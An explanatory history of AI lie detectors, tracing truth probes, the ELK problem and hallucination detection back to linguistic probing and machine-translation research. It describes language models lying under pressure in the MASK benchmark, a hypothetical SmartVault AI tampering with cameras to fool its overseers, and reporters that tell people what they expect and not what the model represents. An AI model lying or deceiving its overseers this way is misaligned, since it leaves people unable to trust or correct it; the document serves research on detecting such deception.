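# Where AI lie detectors came from: linguistic probing, hallucination detection and the eliciting-latent-knowledge agenda

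## Truth probes, the ELK problem and what credit means

An AI lie detector is a method for flagging statements that contradict what a language model represents as true. Many detectors use the model's internal computations rather than its words. From about 2022, researchers found that they could often tell from these computations alone whether a sentence the model was reading or writing was true. People who work on AI safety tend to trace the idea to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed in December 2021. But much of the method came from other research on what language models had learned about grammar, how to catch fluent falsehoods, and how to make models more truthful while they run. How much credit ELK deserves depends on how the detectors work and what ARC asked for.

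### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for every token, several thousand in a large model, called the activation or hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the list from the layer below. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the list as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to.

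The activation over a single token can carry information about the whole sentence before it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked models to label statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run on the same statement about Toronto, which is true, and measured how much the model's answer changed. One group of activations with a large effect was over the end of the statement and its full stop, so they looked for a representation of truth there.

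A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. To train one, a researcher collects labelled sentences, runs each through the model, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fits the classifier to the saved lists. The model stays frozen, meaning that none of its own weights change. A common choice of probe is logistic regression:

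p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid converts w·h + b into p, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true examples and low for the false ones.

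The mean-difference direction, which some papers call "mass mean", takes no fitting at all. One averages the activations of the true sentences, averages those of the false sentences, and subtracts:

d = (mean of true) − (mean of false)

A new sentence gets the score d·h. Both w and d are candidates for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

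They can disagree, as in this invented example with four activations of two coordinates each. Two activations come from sentences about cities and two from sentences about numbers, and changing the topic shifts both coordinates.

| Sentence | Label | h | sigmoid(w·h + b) | d·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 2) | 0.88 | 6 |
| Paris is in Egypt | false | (1, 2) | 0.12 | 2 |
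| Nine is larger than four | true | (−1, −2) | 0.88 | −2 |
| Four is larger than nine | false | (−3, −2) | 0.12 | −6 |

The true points average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0). Because a straight line can separate these points perfectly, training a logistic regression instead turns w towards the direction that leaves the widest gap, here (1, −1). The table uses w = (2, −2) and b = 0. For the Paris–France sentence that gives 2×3 − 2×2 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88.

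AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the true sentences are the positives, which gives four true-false pairs to compare. The logistic probe orders all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The mean-difference score ranks "Nine is larger than four" below "Paris is in Egypt", so it orders three of the four correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75.

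Logistic regression is therefore the better choice if the only goal is to sort sentences. But adding d to the false Paris sentence gives (1, 2) + (2, 0) = (3, 2), the position of its true counterpart. Moving the same point along (1, −1) instead takes it across the boundary at once, but to a place where no true sentence lies. Marks and Tegmark used a similar example to explain why the probe that sorts better may be a worse guide to how a model represents truth, and their experiments supported this. They took directions from statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and used them to try to make the model treat false Spanish–English translations as true. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two probes sorted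 the sentences about equally well.

High accuracy therefore shows less than it seems to. Barez and colleagues point out that a good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. That may be enough for a detector, but the detector still has to track truth itself, and a probe can score well by tracking something that merely accompanies truth in its training sentences.

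### False statements, hallucinations and lies

Researchers have designed detectors for false statements, hallucinations and lies. A false statement does not match the world. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever the model represents internally. A lie contradicts what the model represents as true.

A fact-checker and a truth probe can disagree because a false statement isn't always a lie, and a lie isn't always false. Suppose a model's activations represent Sydney as the capital of Australia. If a student asks for the capital and the model answers "Sydney", the answer is a hallucination but not a lie. A fact-checker would catch the error, but a probe that reads what the model represents as true would not flag it. If someone then instructs the same model to mislead a rival quiz team and it answers "Canberra", the model is lying even though the answer is true.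 The probe, if it works, would flag this answer, and the fact-checker would not.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around this gap. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and take a consistent answer as its belief. They also put the model under pressure, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone with an interest in the falsehood, and count a lie when its statement contradicts that belief. Their definition of lying also requires intent to make someone believe the statement, which they build into the scenarios rather than check case by case. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that rewards correct answers would therefore have ranked many less honest models above more honest ones.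 *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) likewise argues that older tests often confused a model's ignorance with active deception.

Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. A model can deceive by leaving something out, even if every sentence it writes is true. Deception probes, which read activations for signs of deceit in general, aim to catch this too. Role-play is harder still, because when a model plays a character who believes the Earth is flat, it is unclear whether a lie would have to contradict the model's belief or the character's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that truth, deception and lie probes often failed on characters with false beliefs.

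### The problem ARC posed

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates its problem with an AI that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans are far too complicated for people to follow, and a few produce reassuring footage by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some form have represented the tampering, even though people see a diamond on a pedestal.

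The natural remedy is to ask the predictor what happened. ARC's version adds a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly when they are not.

Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, the translator checks which point holds the diamond. A human simulator ignores most of that picture and works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. Their answers to the training questions are identical, so nothing in the data favours the translator, and if the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator fits their labels better. The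 two reporters differ only when the footage is misleading. If it shows the diamond on the pedestal after the diamond is gone, the simulator says the diamond is still there and the translator says it isn't, as a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows.

Christiano and his co-authors wanted a training method that yields the translator in the worst case, however the predictor works internally. They searched for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation where it fails. One such situation, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the proposal. The method must also require only a little more computation than training the predictor alone.

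The report described several proposals and how each could fail. In one, a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. The reporter could still learn to simulate a more careful observer, who would miss tricks that no human could understand. In another, AI assistants teach people more science, but the predictor may still pick up knowledge faster than anyone can explain it. A third penalises complicated reporters, which fails if the predictor's model of the world is so large that translating it requires a more complex reporter than imitating a person does. Penalising answers that are inconsistent across different situations looked more promising, but a bad reporter might learn to appear consistent. Contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method whose paper cited the report, used a different kind of consistency, between a statement and its negation.

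Christiano and colleagues insisted on a worst-case solution, even though today's models might be easy to read. They feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They were still fairly hopeful, and Christiano gave about even odds that a worst-case solution exists.

Today's lie detectors address a somewhat different problem from the one in the ELK report. The report's vault scenario doesn't require any lying, because the predictor has never reported what it represents. The report's questions are about the outside world, and it explicitly sets aside whether the AI is "lying". It also leaves "knowledge" without a formal definition, relying on cases where the model clearly had the information.

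Truth probing and ELK differ even more in their standard of success. An AUROC of 0.99 is an average over a test set, but in ARC's game a single convincing counterexample outweighs it. ARC's report discusses something close to a truth probe when it says that if one neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, one could just look at that neuron. ARC treated this as the easy case, and the hard cases were those in which a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals. A linear probe is little help in those cases.

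The worry about the human simulator does carry over to truth probes almost unchanged, though in a much more modest setting. A truth probe is a sort of reporter, a small classifier that reads a larger model's computation and is trained on sentences that people have labelled. It could learn what people believe instead of what the model represents as true. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their simple, uncontroversial statements.

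### Four kinds of credit

Saying that lie detectors "came from" ELK can mean several things, which call for different evidence.

Credit for a technique belongs to whoever developed its working methods, so most of the credit for probes belongs to research outside ELK. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to studies published between 2015 and 2018, before ARC's ELK report. Many of those studies were about linguistic structure.

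ELK has a better claim to credit for the problem, meaning credit for supplying the goal. Marks and Tegmark cite the report where they state their aim, which is to determine whether a model believes a given statement. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the project page of an open research group, also credits ARC with identifying the problem. But this credit has to be shared, since Christiano and his co-authors wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) deserved "significant epistemic credit" for being interested in a central part of the problem "long before we were".

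An agenda can also earn credit by drawing people and money to a subject, whatever happens to its own ideas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ELK proposals. In a first round, it judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. *ELK prize results* reports a final total of 197 proposals and about $274,000 in awards. These figures show interest in the problem as ARC posed it, but finding out whether any entrants went on to build detectors would require tracing their later work.

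Counterfactual credit is the most demanding kind, because ELK deserves it only for work that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Citations cannot establish this, since researchers readily cite work that gives their project a purpose, even if it didn't cause the project. Better evidence would be the dates, the researchers' accounts of why they began, and above all whether people with no connection to ELK built much the same thing at about the same time. A paper might take its goal from ARC and its classifier from linguistics, and still appear just a few months before similar work by someone who had heard of neither.

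## Probing classifiers in linguistics and deep learning, 2016 to 2021

The kind of classifier that lie detectors use is at least six years older than the ELK report. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) names two 2015 papers as perhaps the first to use it, one by Arne Köhn and the other *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues). Both studied word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the contexts it appears in. Earlier researchers had mostly judged embeddings by whether they improved the results of a larger system. Training a classifier to predict one simple property from an embedding, such as the word's tense or grammatical number, showed more precisely what information the embedding contained.

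According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), three groups, two in language processing and one in computer vision, independently began using linear probes on the intermediate layers of deep networks in 2016. Neural networks had begun to work well without anyone specifying what they should represent, and people wanted to know what the networks had learned. One of the groups, Shi, Padhi and Knight, asked how much syntax a translation system had learned without having any built in.

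### Sentence embeddings and image networks

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied embeddings that compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers. They compared two main kinds. One was simply the average of the sentence's word embeddings. The other was the final state of an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory, which they had trained to reproduce the sentence from that state. They used 150,000 Wikipedia sentences to train their probes and 25,000 others to test them, on three tasks:

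- Length: place the sentence in one of eight length bands. Always guessing the commonest band scores 20.1%.
- Word content: given the sentence embedding and the embedding of a word, decide whether the word occurs in the sentence. Chance is 50%.
- Word order: given the sentence embedding and the embeddings of two of its words, decide which word came first. Chance is again 50%.

Their probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a layer of nonlinear units between input and output. It predicted length from the LSTM states with 82% to 87% accuracy and order with up to 91%. Its accuracy from the averages was also surprisingly high, at 45% to 65% for length and 70% for order, even though averaging discards word order.

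Adi and colleagues then tested word order by giving the probe only the two words, without the sentence embedding. Its accuracy was only about 3 points lower than with the averaged embeddings, but much lower than with the LSTM's. With the averages, the probe had mostly learned which words tend to come first in English, and its accuracy dropped to chance on sentences with shuffled words. The probe could infer sentence length from the size of the numbers in the average, because word embeddings scatter around zero and averages of more words tend to lie closer to it. Researchers later needed similar baselines for truth probes, which can also score well from the wording of their test sentences alone.

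In computer vision, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate classifier to every layer they wanted to study. For layer k, with features h, the probe computes

p = softmax(W·h + b)

where W has one row of weights per image class, and softmax does for many classes what the sigmoid does for two. Because the probes leave the network unchanged, Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. They preferred linear probes partly because fitting one has no false optima to get stuck in. The last layer of an image network is also a linear classifier, so a linear probe on an earlier layer shows how far the network has got in preparing the image for that final step.

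In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 94% after the first group of layers they probed and 31% at the last. This may look odd, because no layer can add information about the photograph that the layer before it lacked. In the notation of information theory, if Z is computed from Y alone and Y from X, then

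I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one variable tells about another. Alain and Bengio's answer was that the layers make information easier to use. The raw bytes of a photo contain everything in the picture, but a person needs the picture to spot a lion in time. So a linear probe measures how accessible a property is, and a poor score doesn't show that the property is absent.

A good probe score doesn't show that training put the property in the network. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the probe's error still fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. Probes were more useful for finding faults. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half, and probes showed that the first half contributed nothing useful, although the network as a whole was learning.

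They credited Montavon and colleagues with a similar starting point in 2011, and pointed out that their own probes need not predict image classes. Probes could test any part of a network for information about any labelled factor. Truth is one such factor, but they didn't mention it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The main objection to probing was that the probe itself learns. If an activation keeps enough detail to identify the input, a powerful enough probe trained on enough examples can learn any task from it. High accuracy might then reflect the probe's training rather than the model's.

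Hewitt and Liang built a test for this. They probed ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs, for parts of speech, using newspaper text in which every word is labelled with one of 45 tags. They then made a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that if "dog" was given tag 12, it had tag 12 in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because they are random. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag, which works well on the test sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

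| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP could memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably reduce this memorisation. Making the hidden layer much smaller did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

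Selectivity could also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first (97.2%), and barely higher than on an untrained network (96.3%). But its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer and the untrained network let the probe identify the word itself, which helps a lot in guessing its part of speech. They proposed thinking of probes as "craftspeople" instead of thermometers, because the result depends on the probe's ability as well as on the representation it is given.

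Linear probes weren't always the better choice. In finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large MLP reached 92.3% and the simplest probe 89.0%. ELMo may encode some of this structure in a nonlinear way that the simple probe misses. But the MLP scored even higher on the matching control task, at 93.0%, so its lead is hard to interpret. Belinkov recounts that others disagreed about the remedy. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, while Voita and Titov proposed measuring a probe's complexity along with its accuracy.

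The objection applies to truth probes because a large probe trained on thousands of labelled statements about cities could learn some geography from the labels and become a version of ARC's human simulator. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are hard to apply here. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A test sentence seldom occurs in the training set, so a probe that has memorised random labels for the training sentences cannot use those labels at test time, however powerful it is. Researchers can still test a truth probe on topics that were absent from its training.

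### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

Even a selective probe may find information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already found evidence that a probe can detect information the model uses. They studied how an LSTM language model chooses between a singular and a plural verb when other nouns stand between the verb and its subject. A probe on the model's top layer predicted the verb's number with an average accuracy of 0.90 on sentences where the model preferred the right verb, but only 0.62 where it preferred the wrong one. When they adjusted the activations just after the subject in the direction that would make the probe more accurate, the model chose the right verb much more often. Later researchers used related methods, known as steering, to make models more truthful.

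*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, had a different result. It tested a network that had to supply missing word endings, and found that the network's internal state largely encoded the information needed for the right ending even when its output was wrong. This is a small example, with no deception involved, of the gap that interested ARC between what a system represents and what it outputs.

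A more systematic test is to delete a property from the activations and see what the model can no longer do. The method came from research on fairness. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to stop a classifier from using race or gender in decisions such as hiring. Their procedure, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear probe w to predict the unwanted property. It then moves every activation to the nearest point at which the probe's score w·h is zero:

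h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

It trains a new probe on the results, removes that one's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the commonest class.

The four invented sentences from the earlier comparison of truth directions show why one round may not be enough. The logistic probe was w = (2, −2). Removing it moves the two true sentences to (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) and the two false ones to (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). All four now lie on one line, but a cut-off on that line still sorts three of them correctly. A second round would move every sentence to (0, 0), erasing the difference between cities and numbers as well as the difference between true and false. Removing the mean-difference direction (2, 0) works better here. It moves both Paris sentences to (0, 2) and both number sentences to (0, −2), so true and false sentences can no longer be told apart but the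 two topics still can. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found something similar in real word embeddings, where one projection based on class averages hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the rest of the space less.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection on embeddings of words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. An MLP's accuracy was still 85.0%, so the embeddings retained gender information that linear probes couldn't detect. *Shielded Representations* (2023) later extended the approach to nonlinear probes.

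In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the tool to BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They removed one grammatical property at a time from its final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Because any damage to the activations might make predictions worse, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

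| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

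Parts of speech are the clearest example of a property that BERT uses. Without part-of-speech information, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful. Surprisingly, BERT did no worse without information about where phrases start, even though a probe could find these points with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing.

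Elazar and colleagues concluded that a high probe score does not mean the model uses the property later. Across six properties, a small sample, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. The phrase-boundary result is also limited, because they suggested that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers, and because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts did lower its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

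In 2021, Belinkov compared the two lines of evidence. Giulianelli's group had shown that a probe can find features a model uses, and Elazar's group had shown that the model doesn't always use the features a probe finds, so researchers have to test each property separately. Marks and Tegmark ran this kind of test on truth when they tried to make LLaMA treat false translations as true.

Belinkov thought that probes could support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but that absolute claims about a representation's quality were hard to defend. He also found few cases where a probing result had helped anyone build a better model. The criticism most relevant to ELK was his last, that a researcher has to choose the property in advance and have labels for it. He knew of only one attempt to avoid this, by Michael, Botha and Tenney, who in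 2020 trained a probe to learn its own categories.

### From grammar to facts

Probes for facts are as old as probes for grammar. Gupta and colleagues took ready-made embeddings of country and city names, learned from news text, and tried to recover entries from Freebase, an online database. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each of 954 attributes of countries and tested it on countries left out of the training data. For yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of an organisation, accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for always guessing the more common answer. For numerical attributes, such as income per head, they ranked the countries by predicted value. A country's rank was typically off by 22% of the length of the list, compared with 35% when they predicted the average for every country.

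Location and wealth were among the easiest attributes for the probe to predict, but it did worse than guessing on countries' official numeric codes. It did well on telephone codes because these follow geography. For instance, codes starting with 2 are mostly African. The embeddings held rough locations but probably no telephone codes, and the probe learned from its labels which codes go with which locations.

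By 2021 researchers were also probing much larger models. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed BERT, GPT-2 and others for geographic information, using short sentences such as "He lives in" followed by a place name. Probes were 81% to 87% accurate at predicting whether two countries share a border, but their predictions of a place's coordinates were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average. The newer models did little better than the old word embeddings. The paper used Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure and reported 0.30 to 0.37 for borders. But its control task shuffled the labels across pairs of countries, and memorising random labels for some pairs does not help a probe predict the labels of new ones. Control accuracy therefore stayed near 50% for every model, and selectivity gave little information beyond plain accuracy.

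The work closest to truth probing appeared in June 2021, six months before the ELK report. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained probes to predict whether propositions were true. They wanted to address a dispute in linguistics over whether a model that learns only from text can represent meaning. They gave two models, BART and T5, short texts in which a situation changes. One set of texts describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other comes from a text-based adventure game with rooms, keys and chests.

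The probe was a linear classifier that took the model's activations over the mention of an object and the same model's encoding of a proposition such as "the second beaker has 2 green". It predicted whether the proposition was true at the end of the text. In the game it could also output "unknown", since the player might not have opened the chest yet. Li and colleagues counted an object as correct only if the probe got every proposition about it right.

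With T5, the probe correctly identified the state of 75.5% of the beakers. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start of the text scored 62.7%, and a probe on an untrained network scored 64.9%, so only about ten percentage points came from what the model had learned. In the game, the probe scored 96.9%, compared with 81.8% for always guessing an object's most common final state. Complete situations were much harder, and even in the game the probe got no more than 53.8% of them entirely right.

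They also tested whether the models used this information. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second drained. Then they took the activations from the first text and replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty. But when T5 continued from this mixture, 75.4% of the instructions it wrote made sense with both empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. This is strong evidence that T5 represents the state of the beakers in a readable form and uses it, although the experiment covered only the simpler of the two worlds. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) was more sceptical. It judged models by their predictions instead of their activations, and concluded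 that they either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

### Ready and missing in December 2021

When ARC published its report, this literature already contained most of the technique needed to build a truth probe. Researchers routinely trained logistic regression on a frozen model's activations and compared layers to find the best one. Their usual checks included untrained networks and random labels, and they could test whether a direction affected the model's output by deleting it or by swapping activations between texts. Li and colleagues had used "true" and "false" as their labels, and named better factual accuracy in generated text as a reason to continue the work.

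Li and colleagues expressly left background knowledge aside and tested whether propositions, such as one about a beaker, were true of the story the model had just read. Gupta's and Liétard's groups did probe for background knowledge, but they predicted a place's attributes from its name. None of these studies gave a model a plain statement like "Paris is in Egypt" and tested whether its activations marked the statement as false. So nobody had tested whether one direction could separate true from false across unrelated subjects, as a general truth probe must, and Li and colleagues had fitted a separate probe for each of their two worlds.

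All of these probes also learned from labels that people or databases could supply. This worked in linguistics, where the annotators already knew the grammar and wanted to learn about the model, but such labels are unavailable in the cases ARC cared about most, in which no human knows the right answer. The models in these studies also had no reason to mislead anyone. Their wrong outputs, as in the Basque experiment, were mistakes, so the literature had no examples of lying on which to train or test a detector.

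## Early detectors of hallucination and ignorance, 2018 to 2022

People who built translation software needed to catch a network's mistakes, not just learn about the network from them as linguists did. The worst mistakes are fluent sentences that have little to do with the original, and a reader who doesn't know the source language cannot easily spot them. From 2018, researchers looked inside translation models for warning signs, and others soon tried to predict when a chatbot would get a question wrong. Both groups had usable detectors by the time contrast-consistent search appeared in December 2022.

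### Translations that ignore the source

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" for a translation with no connection to its source text. They provoked hallucinations by slightly changing the source sentence. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, ran a version of this test that changed the words the model had already written. They measured overlap with a human translation using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, and counted a hallucination when the change lowered a translation's score from at least 20 to 3 or less.

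Agarwal and colleagues also found signs of hallucination inside the networks, including in their attention. A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. At each step, cross-attention gives every source token a weight that determines how much the decoder takes from it.

Hallucinations also occur without any disturbance to the input. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, studied two common kinds, detached translations and "oscillatory" ones, which repeat words or phrases. They could produce both by adding particular patterns of noise to the training data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, split the fluent cases by severity into strongly and fully detached. In a fully detached example,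 a German sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." In a strongly detached one, a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there. Guerreiro et al. did not count a mistranslated name as a hallucination, because the output was still an attempt to translate that part of the sentence.

This definition compares the output with the source, not with the world. A faithful translation of a false sentence is therefore not a hallucination, while the output about friendly staff is one even if the staff were friendly. A detector for this kind of hallucination does not need to represent truth.

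### Attention, confidence and source contribution

Most earlier studies had tested detectors on artificially provoked hallucinations, but Guerreiro and colleagues wanted natural ones. They trained a German–English translation model on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million sentence pairs, removed noisy pairs from the rest, and had the model translate the remaining 1.3 million or so sentences. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 translations that at least one of ten detection methods had flagged. Of these flagged translations, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had lesser errors and 294 were hallucinations.

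The simplest attention test worked poorly. It flagged translations for which the model had put most of its attention on the marker that ends the source sentence, which researchers had believed was a sign of hallucination, but almost all of those translations were correct. This may be because attending to the marker is a routine way of skipping the source for a step. Ferrando and colleagues found that their model did it when relying on the words it had already written. Counting the source words that received little attention worked much better, but the best method caught nearly all the hallucinations that this count did.

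That method was sequence log-probability, the average confidence of the model in the tokens it wrote:

(1/L) Σ log P(y_k | y_1, …, y_(k−1), x)

Here x is the source sentence, y_k is the k-th token of the translation and L is the number of tokens. The model computes these probabilities as it translates. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* had already used such by-products to judge translation quality. At detecting hallucinations, log-probability matched COMET, a strong automatic metric that needs a human translation for comparison.

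Hallucinations were also unstable. When Guerreiro and colleagues ran the model again with random units switched off, the new translations varied widely, and many were good. They took 200 translations flagged by log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each, and used a separate quality model to choose among them. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, went further into the model, in a paper from the same month as contrast-consistent search. If a hallucination is detached from its source, they reasoned, the source should contribute little to it. They measured this with ALTI+, a method that Ferrando and colleagues had developed. It relies on the fact that the output of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one from each input token, apart from some constant terms.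 An input counts for more if its vector t_j lies closer to the total y:

c_j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − t_j‖) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − t_k‖)

The bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Suppose a source word supplies (2, 1) and an earlier word of the translation supplies (1, 0). Their total is (3, 1), which has size 4, and the two vectors lie at distances 1 and 3 from it. The source word's share is then (4 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 75%. ALTI+ combines such shares across the layers to trace each one back to the original tokens. The result is approximate because ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward layers and the final choice of word. For each token of the translation, Dale and colleagues added up the shares of all the source tokens, then averaged these sums over the translation.

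They tested this score on the sample from Guerreiro's group, in which they counted 323 hallucinations instead of 294. The table compares it with log-probability and two outside models: COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality, and LaBSE, which measures how close two sentences in different languages are in meaning. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector catches 90% of all hallucinations.

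| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all (%) | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9 | 0.935 | 31.0 |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5 | 0.987 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2 | 0.661 | 6.0 |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9 | 0.985 | 70.3 |

For fully detached translations, source contribution more than doubled the precision of log-probability and came close to the best outside model. For hallucinations in general it was hardly useful at this setting. Its precision was 12.5%, while flagging translations at random would have given about 9.5%, the share of hallucinations in the sample. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole translation hides cases in which only part of it is detached. The precision figures are also a poor guide to everyday use, because some detector had already flagged every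 translation in the sample as suspicious.

Some of this work did use probes. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) compared a model's layers on ordinary and hallucinated examples and linked hallucination to weak encoder embeddings and fragile cross-attention. It cites Adi's 2016 study of sentence embeddings, so here the method did come from linguistic probing. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) used provoked hallucinations to identify patterns of source contribution that indicate hallucination. A detector based on these patterns also worked on natural hallucinations.

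ELK had no visible part in this work. The papers by Agarwal's and Raunak's groups are older than the ARC report, and Ferrando and colleagues do not cite it. The translation research did reach people who built truth probes. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) begins its review of earlier research with Dale's paper. Like the translation researchers, Azaria and Mitchell wanted to catch errors from a model's internal state, but they wanted to judge whether a statement is true when there is no source text to compare it with. Source contribution cannot do that, so they needed a different technique.

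### Teaching a chatbot to hedge

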